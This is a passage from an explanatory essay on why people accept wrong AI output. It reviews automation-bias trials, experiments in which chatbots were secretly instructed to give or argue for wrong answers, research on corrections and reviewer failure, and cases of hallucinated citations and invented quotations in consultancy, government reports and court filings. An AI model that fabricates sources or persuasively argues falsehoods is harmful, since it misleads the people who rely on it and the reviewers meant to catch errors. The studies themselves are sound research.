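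The trial had no group without AI, so the difference between its groups could reflect the benefit of good advice, the harm from bad advice, or both. For example, if physicians working alone would have scored 61%, good advice raised that to 85%, and they ignored bad advice, the group with errors would have scored 85% on the three cases with good advice and 61% on the three with bad advice. That averages 73%, which is what the trial found. The mammogram figures have the same weakness, since they compare right suggestions with wrong ones. Skitka's comparison of missed events doesn't, because half of her students had no aid.

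Other evidence suggests that some of the gap is real harm from incorrect advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been at baseline. The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with incorrect AI output.

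*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a remedy. The trial repeated much of the Pakistani design with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 physicians who had also had AI training. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw its general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating that three other language models gave each recommendation, and scored 7.6 points higher. Both groups faced deliberate errors in three of the six cases, so the trial doesn't replicate the finding that errors lower scores. It does suggest that physicians still needed help despite the better model and their training, because the ratings would have made little difference if they were already using the recommendations well.

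Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) recounts a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed well alone. Some physicians must have missed or rejected suggestions that would have helped. A later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement.

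The gain from taking good AI advice can be much larger than the loss from automation bias. BrainFacts reports a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. With an AI's help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, which would be fewer than two in every 100 diagnoses. Without the AI, clinicians made about nine more mistakes per 100, so withdrawing it to eliminate automation bias would have led to more wrong diagnoses.

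None of these studies isolates the effect of fluent writing. Both groups in Qazi's trial read recommendations from ChatGPT, and the researchers varied whether the advice was right, so a difference in fluency can't explain the difference in scores. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. According to another review, *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, warnings that fluent output encourages people to accept it too soon come from opinion pieces and surveys.

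In the mammogram experiment, a bare category was enough to mislead very experienced radiologists, so fluency may not be necessary, though it could still add to the effect. Researchers could test this by giving doctors a wrong diagnosis in ChatGPT's usual prose, in clumsy notes with the same reasoning, or as just the name of a disease, and comparing each group with doctors who got no advice.

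## How often people act on AI answers without checking them

Premise 3 is that readers often settle on a view, or act, before they check. In the grants officer's case, the question is whether she looked for the audit before writing her note, regardless of why she believed the sentence about it. Researchers can measure how often people skip this check by secretly making an AI give wrong answers.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is secretly wrong

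*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

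In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles on their own, and another 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. This second group opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles.

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
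|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People's accuracy rose by about 25 points when they had access to a chatbot that was right and fell by about 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15) when the chatbot was wrong. These averages include puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect when they did open it was presumably larger.

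Accounts of the study differ on whether people accepted 73% or 80% of the wrong answers. Both figures are in the paper, but they have different denominators. The 42% below comes from multiplying two of the paper's figures.

| Wrong answers accepted | Out of |
|---|---|
| 79.8% | Puzzles in the first experiment where the chatbot was wrong and the person consulted it |
| 73.2% | The same, across all three experiments |
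| 42% | All puzzles in the first experiment where the chatbot was wrong, whether or not the person consulted it |

The 14-point drop is a better estimate of the harm than the other figures, which don't measure how many people the chatbot misled. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have made a mistake anyway.

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the result. However, they inferred which had happened from people's answers, without observing how people thought. They counted following a wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Someone who wrongly worked out for herself that the ball costs 10 cents,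 then found that the chatbot agreed, would therefore have counted as surrendering. The 73% probably overstates how often people stopped thinking when the chatbot was wrong.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those who didn't. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, their accuracy rose too, but only by five or six points. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

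### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure did not make people rely on the chatbot more. The 228 of 485 people who had only 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chatbot for 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for people without a time limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% and 75%). The time limit mainly made people worse at the puzzles, with or without help. It also made them worse at recovering from bad advice. They rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 points less often than people without a time limit.

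People in a hurry solved 33% of puzzles without a chatbot. Those who used it at least twice solved 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%.

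| Puzzles solved correctly | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender, and people who received them did reject more wrong answers. But these people also became much better at solving puzzles alone. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored about 19 points lower than they did without it, compared with about 12 points lower for the unpaid group. The scores for working alone come from one puzzle per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 may be chance. Still, there is no sign that motivation reduced how much the chatbot's errors lowered people's scores.

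Sometimes the best answer is "I don't know", as it would have been if someone had asked the officer about the applicant's audits. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to give that answer, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

The third experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without money. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the researchers gave the assistant a track record by telling it to argue for the right answer every time with some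 participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, they told it to argue against each participant's own answer.

The best test is the third of their four experiments, with 420 students. There, the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the assistant was always arguing for a wrong answer. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. Among those who talked with the assistant, this many gave up their correct answer:

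| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The first column shows that people learned to follow the reliable assistant and ignore the unreliable one. But the 67% are people who gave up something they knew because an assistant with a perfect record contradicted it. Feedback protected students from an assistant that was usually wrong but made them more vulnerable to a rare mistake by one that was usually right. The grants officer's tool is usually right, so more feedback on its ordinary work might have made her trust the audit sentence more.

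Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The students did catch some of its errors. In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But students who had rejected one false claim were no more suspicious of the next. In the first experiment, which included feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still changed 61% of their answers to a final question they were unsure about.

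About half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer was correct. That line changed 17% of final answers, while a conversation changed 42%. Talking with an AI can therefore influence answers much more than seeing its answer alone, but smooth wording may not explain the whole difference, because a conversation also contains arguments and replies to objections.

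The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. People ended up with the answer the AI argued for 83% of the time, and with the human's 65% of the time. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, people adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, and about half the time they had to defend an answer they had originally rejected. The AI's messages were also roughly four times as long as theirs. The experiment shows that an AI can be more persuasive than a layperson on physics puzzles, but it didn't include human experts.

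Across the four experiments, the AI changed people's answers 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth's advantage was about 17 percentage points for people who had been 90% confident and one point for those who had been 50% confident. People tend to ask an AI about things they aren't sure of, so the truth may have little advantage in everyday use. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The smaller gap for the AI may mean that it is better at arguing for falsehoods, but the difference from the human gap could be due to chance.

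These experiments can't show how often people skip a check, because the researchers told participants not to look anything up. They measure how well people can judge an AI by its arguments alone, as the officer would have to if she read only the summary. They may also overstate the danger of accidental errors, since the assistant was arguing as hard as it could to win.

### When the source is one click away

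*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could easily check an AI assistant's answers. The researchers asked 917 people questions about videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some had only the videos, and others also had an assistant that could process them. For one group, the assistant gave correct answers in the first two rounds and then, without warning, plausible wrong answers in the third.

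The short videos lasted less than a minute and the long ones one to five minutes. Even so, people in the third round with the deceptive assistant answered 45% of questions about short videos, and 60% about long ones, without watching the part that contained the answer. Only about 20% of those answers were correct, about 30 points lower than for people who had no assistant and hadn't watched that part either. Among people who did watch it, those with the deceptive assistant were only five to nine points less accurate than those without one. People chose whether to watch, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who did.

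Confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one. A minority apparently became suspicious of the deceptive assistant. The share of answers for which people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video rose from 8% to 16% for short videos, and from 10% to 14% for long ones. For short videos, people with the deceptive assistant took slightly longer than people with no assistant and were no more accurate.

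Skipping the video had been a good strategy until then. With the helpful assistant, people who didn't watch the relevant part were only five to eight points less accurate than those who did, and the assistant generally saved time. As Møller and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment therefore shows what happens when an assistant suddenly fails people who had good reason to skip the video.

Yazan and colleagues found that a warm tone made people agree more with wrong answers. They also used a browser extension to record which pages their 199 participants opened. Each person saw a chatbot's answers to six hard questions, half of them wrong, with a web-search button underneath. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which isn't a single animal.

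Most participants checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two opened at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether they checked. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check, as were people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

The real share of non-checkers was probably higher, because Yazan and colleagues removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished the survey in under five minutes. They did this before the analysis because such people hadn't made a meaningful effort. The exclusion is reasonable for cleaning survey data, but it also removes the people whose behaviour best fits premise 3.

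Opening more websites didn't make people more accurate. The researchers chose questions for which search results were confusing, so this isn't evidence that web search is useless in general, but it does show that people can look something up and still miss a mistake. People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, but this was clear only when the original chatbot had been right. Consulting a second AI seems to have reassured people about correct answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones.

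### What users do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 cases outside the laboratory in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on with no visible objection.

People didn't necessarily accept the other 71% of answers unchecked. Some will have looked the answer up elsewhere, which the records can't show. Other features of the data make users seem more careful than they are. Biswas and Lin could count an answer only if the user replied to it, so the figures leave out anyone who copied an answer into a report and closed the window. They also counted "Are you sure?" as checking, although it sends the question back to the same model. Nobody recorded which answers were wrong, so we can't tell from the 28.7% whether the answers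 users challenged were the wrong ones.

The conversations also came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to have them collected. A language model sorted the replies, and a human who reviewed a sample of those it had labelled as checks or challenges agreed with about nine in ten of the labels.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned 71% or more of the answers. Biswas and Lin found that 14% of conversations about technical help were in this group, but only 5% of those about writing. One likely reason is that bad code often fails when the user runs it, whereas a false sentence in a summary doesn't produce an error message.

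Biswas and Lin's software detected references to research, reports, experts or other outside authorities in 32% of chatbot answers, though perhaps a third of these detections were false alarms. Only 1.3% of the saved answers contained a web address, so users who wanted to check a source would usually have had to find it themselves.

### Who resists wrong answers

In two studies, people who felt they knew a subject were no less likely to be swayed by AI. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave better initial answers, but the AI changed their minds just as often. Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Perhaps a wrong answer feels like confirmation when it fits what someone half remembers. Both studies relied on people's ratings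 of their own knowledge, so the results may not apply to real specialists. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than novices.

Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy hard thinking, was a better predictor. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on it, or on a two-minute reasoning test, were less likely to end up with the chatbot's wrong answers. Jones and colleagues also found a modest effect, with a person one standard deviation above average in need for cognition about four percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer.

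Trust in AI predicted the opposite in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but distrust has a drawback too. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong and more accurate when it was right. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected both its right and wrong answers. Familiarity with how chatbots work seemed more useful, because it was associated with better accuracy when the chatbot was wrong and no clear difference when it was right.

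All these results are correlations. Participants also reported their trust after the task, so what they had just experienced may have affected their answers.

### When not checking makes sense

Someone could accept all of this evidence and deny that people are doing anything wrong. Checking takes time, and most AI answers are right. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically better than the person using it. Checking is worthwhile only if:

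error rate × loss from an error × chance of catching it > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong decision costs $5,000, and a check takes $30 of staff time and catches 80% of errors. If 2% of the AI's answers are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.8 = $80 on average, so it is worth doing. If only 0.5% are wrong, it saves $20, and a sensible person will skip it. The check breaks even at an error rate of 0.75%.

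Now suppose that an office makes 1,000 such decisions and replaces the first tool with the second:

| | 2% wrong, all checked | 0.5% wrong, none checked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 5 |
| Loss from errors | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of checking | $30,000 | $0 |
| **Total cost** | **$50,000** | **$25,000** |

The better tool halves the total cost, so the office is right to adopt it and stop checking, although slightly more errors get through than before. If the error rate fell further, to 0.3%, only three errors would get through, and the office would have both lower costs and fewer errors than before. An office that had never checked anything would also benefit, because its errors would fall from 20 to five. Better models can therefore do less harm overall even when nobody checks for the remaining errors.

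The same rule limits what the experiments can show. In Shaw and Nave's first two, a wrong answer cost people nothing, so they had no financial reason to check. Even in the third, the reward was small. If someone expected half of the chatbot's answers to be wrong and could solve 64% of puzzles alone, working through a puzzle would earn her about 0.5 × $0.20 × 0.64, or six cents, plus a better chance in the lottery. Acceptance rates of 73% or 80% are a poor guide to what she would do with $5,000 at stake. However, high stakes don't guarantee that people will check. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* didn't, even though they risked their reputations.

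People need a rough idea of the error rate to apply the rule, and the evidence suggests they often don't have one. Students in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback treated an assistant that had always been wrong much like one that had always been right. Participants in Møller and colleagues' study stayed just as confident when their assistant began to deceive them. These people may have been right to save effort, but they weren't weighing the effort saved against the actual risk of error.

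The 80% catch rate may also be too high. If a search mostly turns up misleading pages, as it did for Yazan and colleagues' questions, a check might catch only 30% of errors. At an error rate of 2%, the check would then save $30, the same amount it costs. Making checks easier or more reliable can therefore change whether checking is rational, even if the AI stays the same.

The officer could also check only the statements that matter most. Most of the 20 statements in a summary wouldn't change the decision even if they were false, so errors in them would cause almost no loss. The audit sentence decided the case, so checking that sentence alone could be well worth $30 even if checking the whole page was not.

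The officer may still have little reason to check, because most of the loss falls on someone else. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs the applicant $4,500 and the officer $500 in embarrassment and extra work. At a 2% error rate, the check is worth $80 to the two of them together but only $8 to her, so she could skip it even if she knew the error rate exactly and reasoned perfectly.

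## Why a later review may fail to undo a false statement

Suppose the grants officer's colleague looks for the 2023 audit, finds that it never happened and tells her before the rejection letter goes out. Premise 4 is that she may still decide differently than if she had never read the sentence.

### Numbers and stories that outlast a correction

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune that always stopped at 10 or 65. People were asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't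 reduce the effect.

Anchoring has replicated well since. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested four anchoring questions on 36 groups of participants and found large effects.

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a number from a spun wheel shifted participants' estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Presumably nobody thought the number was evidence, so an anchor can affect a reviewer who doesn't believe it. If an officer's note puts an applicant's risk at 8 out of 10, a colleague who would otherwise have said 4 might say 6 and feel that he had made up his own mind. The effect may be weaker than in the experiment, because he has an application to read and the participants were given no other information.

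The continued influence effect concerns statements that people believed and then learned were false. Johnson and Seifert (1994) studied it in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, using Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's earlier story about a warehouse fire. Participants read short messages about the fire one at a time and could not look back. An early message reported that oil paint cans and gas cylinders had been in a closet near where the fire started. Some participants later read a correction saying the closet had been empty. Everyone then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the toxic smoke.

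Many people who had read the correction, and could recall it, still blamed the paint and gas for the fire, far more often than a control group who had never read about them. Whether the correction came straight after the false message or several messages later made little difference. People mentioned the paint and gas less when the story also gave them another explanation, in the form of evidence of arson.

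The usual explanation is that people prefer a complete story that is partly false to an incomplete one. The paint and gas accounted for the smoke and heat, and an empty closet doesn't. The audit sentence could work similarly. Once the officer believes that the applicant has weak controls, a late annual report and a large restricted fund start to look like signs of them. After her colleague corrects the audit sentence, the late report still looks worse to her than it would have if she had read it first.

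Continuing to give a withdrawn claim some weight may be partly reasonable. If a police officer reports gas cylinders and then withdraws the claim, a reader might suspect that there was something behind it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a hallucination, since the model had no grounds for the claim. Telling the officer who read about the audit that the tool made it up explains why the sentence was there, which a bare "this is wrong" would not. But the explanation may not help much, since in an experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers, corrections worked equally well whether they attributed the falsehood to deliberate deception or to an honest mistake.

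### A misleading article by ChatGPT

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested warnings and corrections on AI text, with 1,223 US adults in total. Most participants read an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article on instructions to be one-sided, and the researchers edited it. For the second experiment, they also had ChatGPT invent evidence, including a study by a "Professor Michael Roberts" at a conference that never took place. A control group read something harmless.

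After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society. People who had read the misleading article agreed more. Naming ChatGPT or a human, "Alex Kennedy", as the article's author made no clear difference.

Some participants first read a passage warning them that AI systems can be biased and invent facts, a type of warning psychologists call inoculation. In both experiments, it lowered people's trust in AI text generally but did not clearly reduce the effect of the article they then read. A one-line disclaimer after the article had no measurable effect. Someone can agree that AI is unreliable and still not know what is wrong with a particular article.

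In the second experiment, another group read a 77-word correction straight after the article. It told them that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect, and it summarised the usual criticisms of the theory. A further group got both the warning and the correction. Spearing and colleagues report the differences between groups as test statistics. Converted into standard deviations, on the assumption that the groups were equal in size, they come to:

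| What people read besides the article | Agreement above the control group | Share of the influence remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 100% |
| Warning before | 0.60 | 70% |
| Correction after | 0.48 | 57% |
| Both | 0.20 | 24% |

An almost immediate correction removed a little under half of the article's influence. The 57% that remained is a rough estimate because each group had only about 100 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. With the combination, the estimate was 24%. The true figure could be zero, which is why the researchers conclude that the combination eliminated the influence, but it could also be as high as 50%.

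The correction had a statistically significant effect and the warning's effect narrowly missed significance, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. Some summaries therefore overstate the results by saying that only corrections work.

A colleague's correction might work better than the one in this study, which didn't address the article's seven arguments individually. Spearing and colleagues note that more detailed corrections generally work better, and they cite an earlier analysis by Walter and Murphy in which corrections had an average effect on belief of 0.82 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.36 in their own study. The researchers had also chosen the seven most persuasive of 20 statements, whereas accidental errors aren't selected for persuasiveness. Finally, the questions were about economic policy, and someone who learns that "some" of the arguments for a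 policy were misleading may reasonably still think a little better of it than before reading the article, so not all of the remaining 57% is a mistake.

A partial correction can leave a decision unchanged. Suppose the officer would have given the applicant 7 out of 10 but lowered her rating to 4 after reading the audit sentence. The foundation funds anyone with at least 6. If 57% of that drop remained after her colleague corrected her, she would give the applicant 5.3 and still recommend rejection. The correction would have to remove at least two thirds of the drop to change the outcome.

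Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings might work better if people had to do something with them. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* describes a test of this idea in which 400 people took part, using a misleading AI article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants only read an explanation of how AI text can mislead, while others also did an educational activity. Both versions reduced the article's influence on beliefs about sunscreen, and adding the activity reduced it further, but neither eliminated it.

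These results are more encouraging for warnings than those of the economics experiments. Perhaps people doubt a health scare more readily than an economic argument, or perhaps the warning in the economics experiments had an effect too small to detect. But in both studies, everyone who was warned then read a misleading article, so it is unknown whether the warnings helped people tell misleading articles from accurate ones or would have made them equally suspicious of both.

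### Reviewers are readers too

A reviewer can correct an error only after noticing it, and reviewers read the same polished text as everyone else. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The first round had ten questions about real events, the second had seven about everyday problems, and the third had six with traps, such as a request to describe an event that never happened. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and that well-formed wrong answers then passed as credible.

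The evaluators tended to reward longer answers and those with more references. They often gave answers good marks for credibility even when the sources were irrelevant or didn't open, and they rarely complained about padding. One evaluator marked a chatbot down for leaving out other examples when the question had asked for only one.

One trap question asked what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported a problem. This failure, which Oliveira and colleagues treat as striking, is milder than it sounds, because anyone who read the answer from the beginning would have learned that the charter didn't exist.

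The study at best suggests that density affected how the evaluators judged. All three evaluators belonged to the research team. The questions changed from round to round, and the answer format changed from five-point ratings to yes-or-no. Any of these changes could have affected the evaluators' judgments instead. The study does show that people who study AI for a living can miss errors even when they know they are looking for them.

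The evaluators also disagreed a lot. For an answer about catching a train to a meeting, one gave the lowest mark for relevance, one the middle mark and one the highest. Such disagreement makes chatbots harder to score, but it can help a review, because two people who make different mistakes can catch each other's.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of errors. If they work independently, the second will catch 70% of what the first missed, and only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors will get past both. If the second simply defers to the first, 30% will. There are also cases in between:

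| How the second reviewer works | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|
| Independently, with all errors equally hard to spot | 9% |
| Independently, with half the errors easy and half hard | 18% |
| Defers half the time | 19.5% |
| Always defers | 30% |

In the second row, every reviewer catches all of the easy errors and 40% of the hard ones, which still averages 70%. The two reviewers don't talk or see each other's notes, yet twice as many errors get through as in the first row, because both find the same errors hard. An invented audit is a hard error for anyone who has only the summary and the application, so the foundation should expect a second reader, even a conscientious one, to catch fewer errors than the 9% figure implies.

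A second reviewer can also make matters worse. If the first reviewer relaxes because someone else will look at the file, and catches only half of the errors, the other half will get through when the second reviewer defers to the first. The foundation would have done better with one careful reviewer. Something like this may have happened in Skitka's flight simulator, where a second crew member made no measurable difference, although the co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic.

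Review is still worthwhile, since one person who catches 70% of errors already does a great deal of good. But the calculation implies that the value of a second person's approval depends almost entirely on whether that person looks at something other than the first person's work.

### Invented sources in consultants' and government reports

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on the computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, which cost the government about A$440,000, cited academic work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's own reviewers should have caught these errors, and the department that accepted and published the report could have. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed them, partly because he knew the field well enough to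 doubt that a colleague had written one of the books. Deloitte published a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

The department maintained that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. Perhaps the invented references never affected the conclusions, since consultants may well reach a conclusion first and look for references afterwards. Or perhaps the false evidence shaped the Deloitte team's views, and the team kept its recommendations after deleting that evidence, as the readers of the warehouse story kept their views. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. According to AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* (2026), Deloitte Canada had a similar incident a month later and also submitted an amended report.

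In May 2026 EY Canada withdrew a report on loyalty schemes. One investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. AB magazine points out a simpler error. The executive summary valued all loyalty points at over $200 billion and said 30–50% of them were unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at over $200 billion. A reader could have found this contradiction without checking any sources. Participants in Park and colleagues' study caught most contradictions when asked to look for them, so the most likely explanation is that nobody at EY read the whole report closely, and better or worse prose would not have changed that.

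KPMG's case came the following month. Its report on how businesses use AI, *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, contained false claims about the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, found the errors and the *Financial Times* verified them. All four organisations disputed the claims. According to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*, GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 attached a paraphrased title or some invented part to a real source.

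Those 28 are more troubling than pure inventions because a reviewer who searches for a paraphrased title will often find something close to it and move on. KPMG's reviewers could also have emailed the four organisations, which would have settled the matter.

KPMG dropped the report, according to trade coverage listed in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The database dates the incident to October 2025, so the false case studies had probably circulated for over half a year. No one has identified a client who bought or built anything because of them. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems repeat a false claim because a respected firm published it. Tian's company profits from this worry, but the mechanism is plausible, and withdrawing a report doesn't correct the sources that have already repeated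 its claims. A reader who later finds the claim about the railway in three places may have no way of knowing that all three came from KPMG.

In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published *The MAHA Report* on chronic disease in children. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of its sources didn't exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told them she hadn't written it. Some links contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves behind. The commission's staff and the White House should have checked the references. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and officials replaced the report with a corrected version, insisting that the substance was the same. The report was meant to be the basis for a national strategy, but no one has shown that any particular policy was based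 on an invented study.

Outsiders (an academic, a software company and a newsroom) found the errors in all of these cases except perhaps EY's. This doesn't show that internal review fails, because no newspaper reports a false reference that an internal reviewer deletes before publication. The public cases would look the same if internal review caught 99% of errors. They also over-represent invented references, which an outsider can check in a minute. A false sentence with no reference, like the one about the audit, is much less likely to make the news.

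### Invented cases in court

Courts are a better place to look, because the other side has a reason to check and judges explain their decisions in writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the count on 23 November 2026 as 2,334. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

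New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a real issue for the courts, and has concluded that they are a fairly small one. He told Robert the number of cases seems low to him, given everything else.

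The figures don't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how many filings contain invented material that went unnoticed, or how many involve AI at all. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate that it doesn't systematically track such incidents nationally. The 376 cases in a quarter are close to the whole problem if courts catch nine in ten invented citations, but only a small part of it if they catch one in ten. The decline is encouraging either way, unless people have become worse at catching invented citations. But it mainly concerns citations to cases that don't exist, which take less time to check than real cases that don't support the argument.

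Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. They had no colleague to review their work, so most of the database shows what happens without a review rather than when a review fails. Large law firms do have reviewers, yet Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite US firm, had to apologise to a judge in April 2026 for a filing with several hallucinations, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

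Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who submit invented citations still win because they were right on the merits. In those cases the later check worked, because the judge found the false citations, disregarded them and decided the case on the rest.

Lawyers seem to find it harder to withdraw a false statement once they have filed it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely for what they did after the other side had questioned six invented cases. The lawyers stood by the cases and submitted what looked like copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. They may have done so out of fear rather than because they believed the cases were real. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes a 2026 case in which lawyers for a campaign group were caught citing fake cases and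 filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. A correction is only as reliable as the method used to make it, and people in a hurry tend to use the same tool again.

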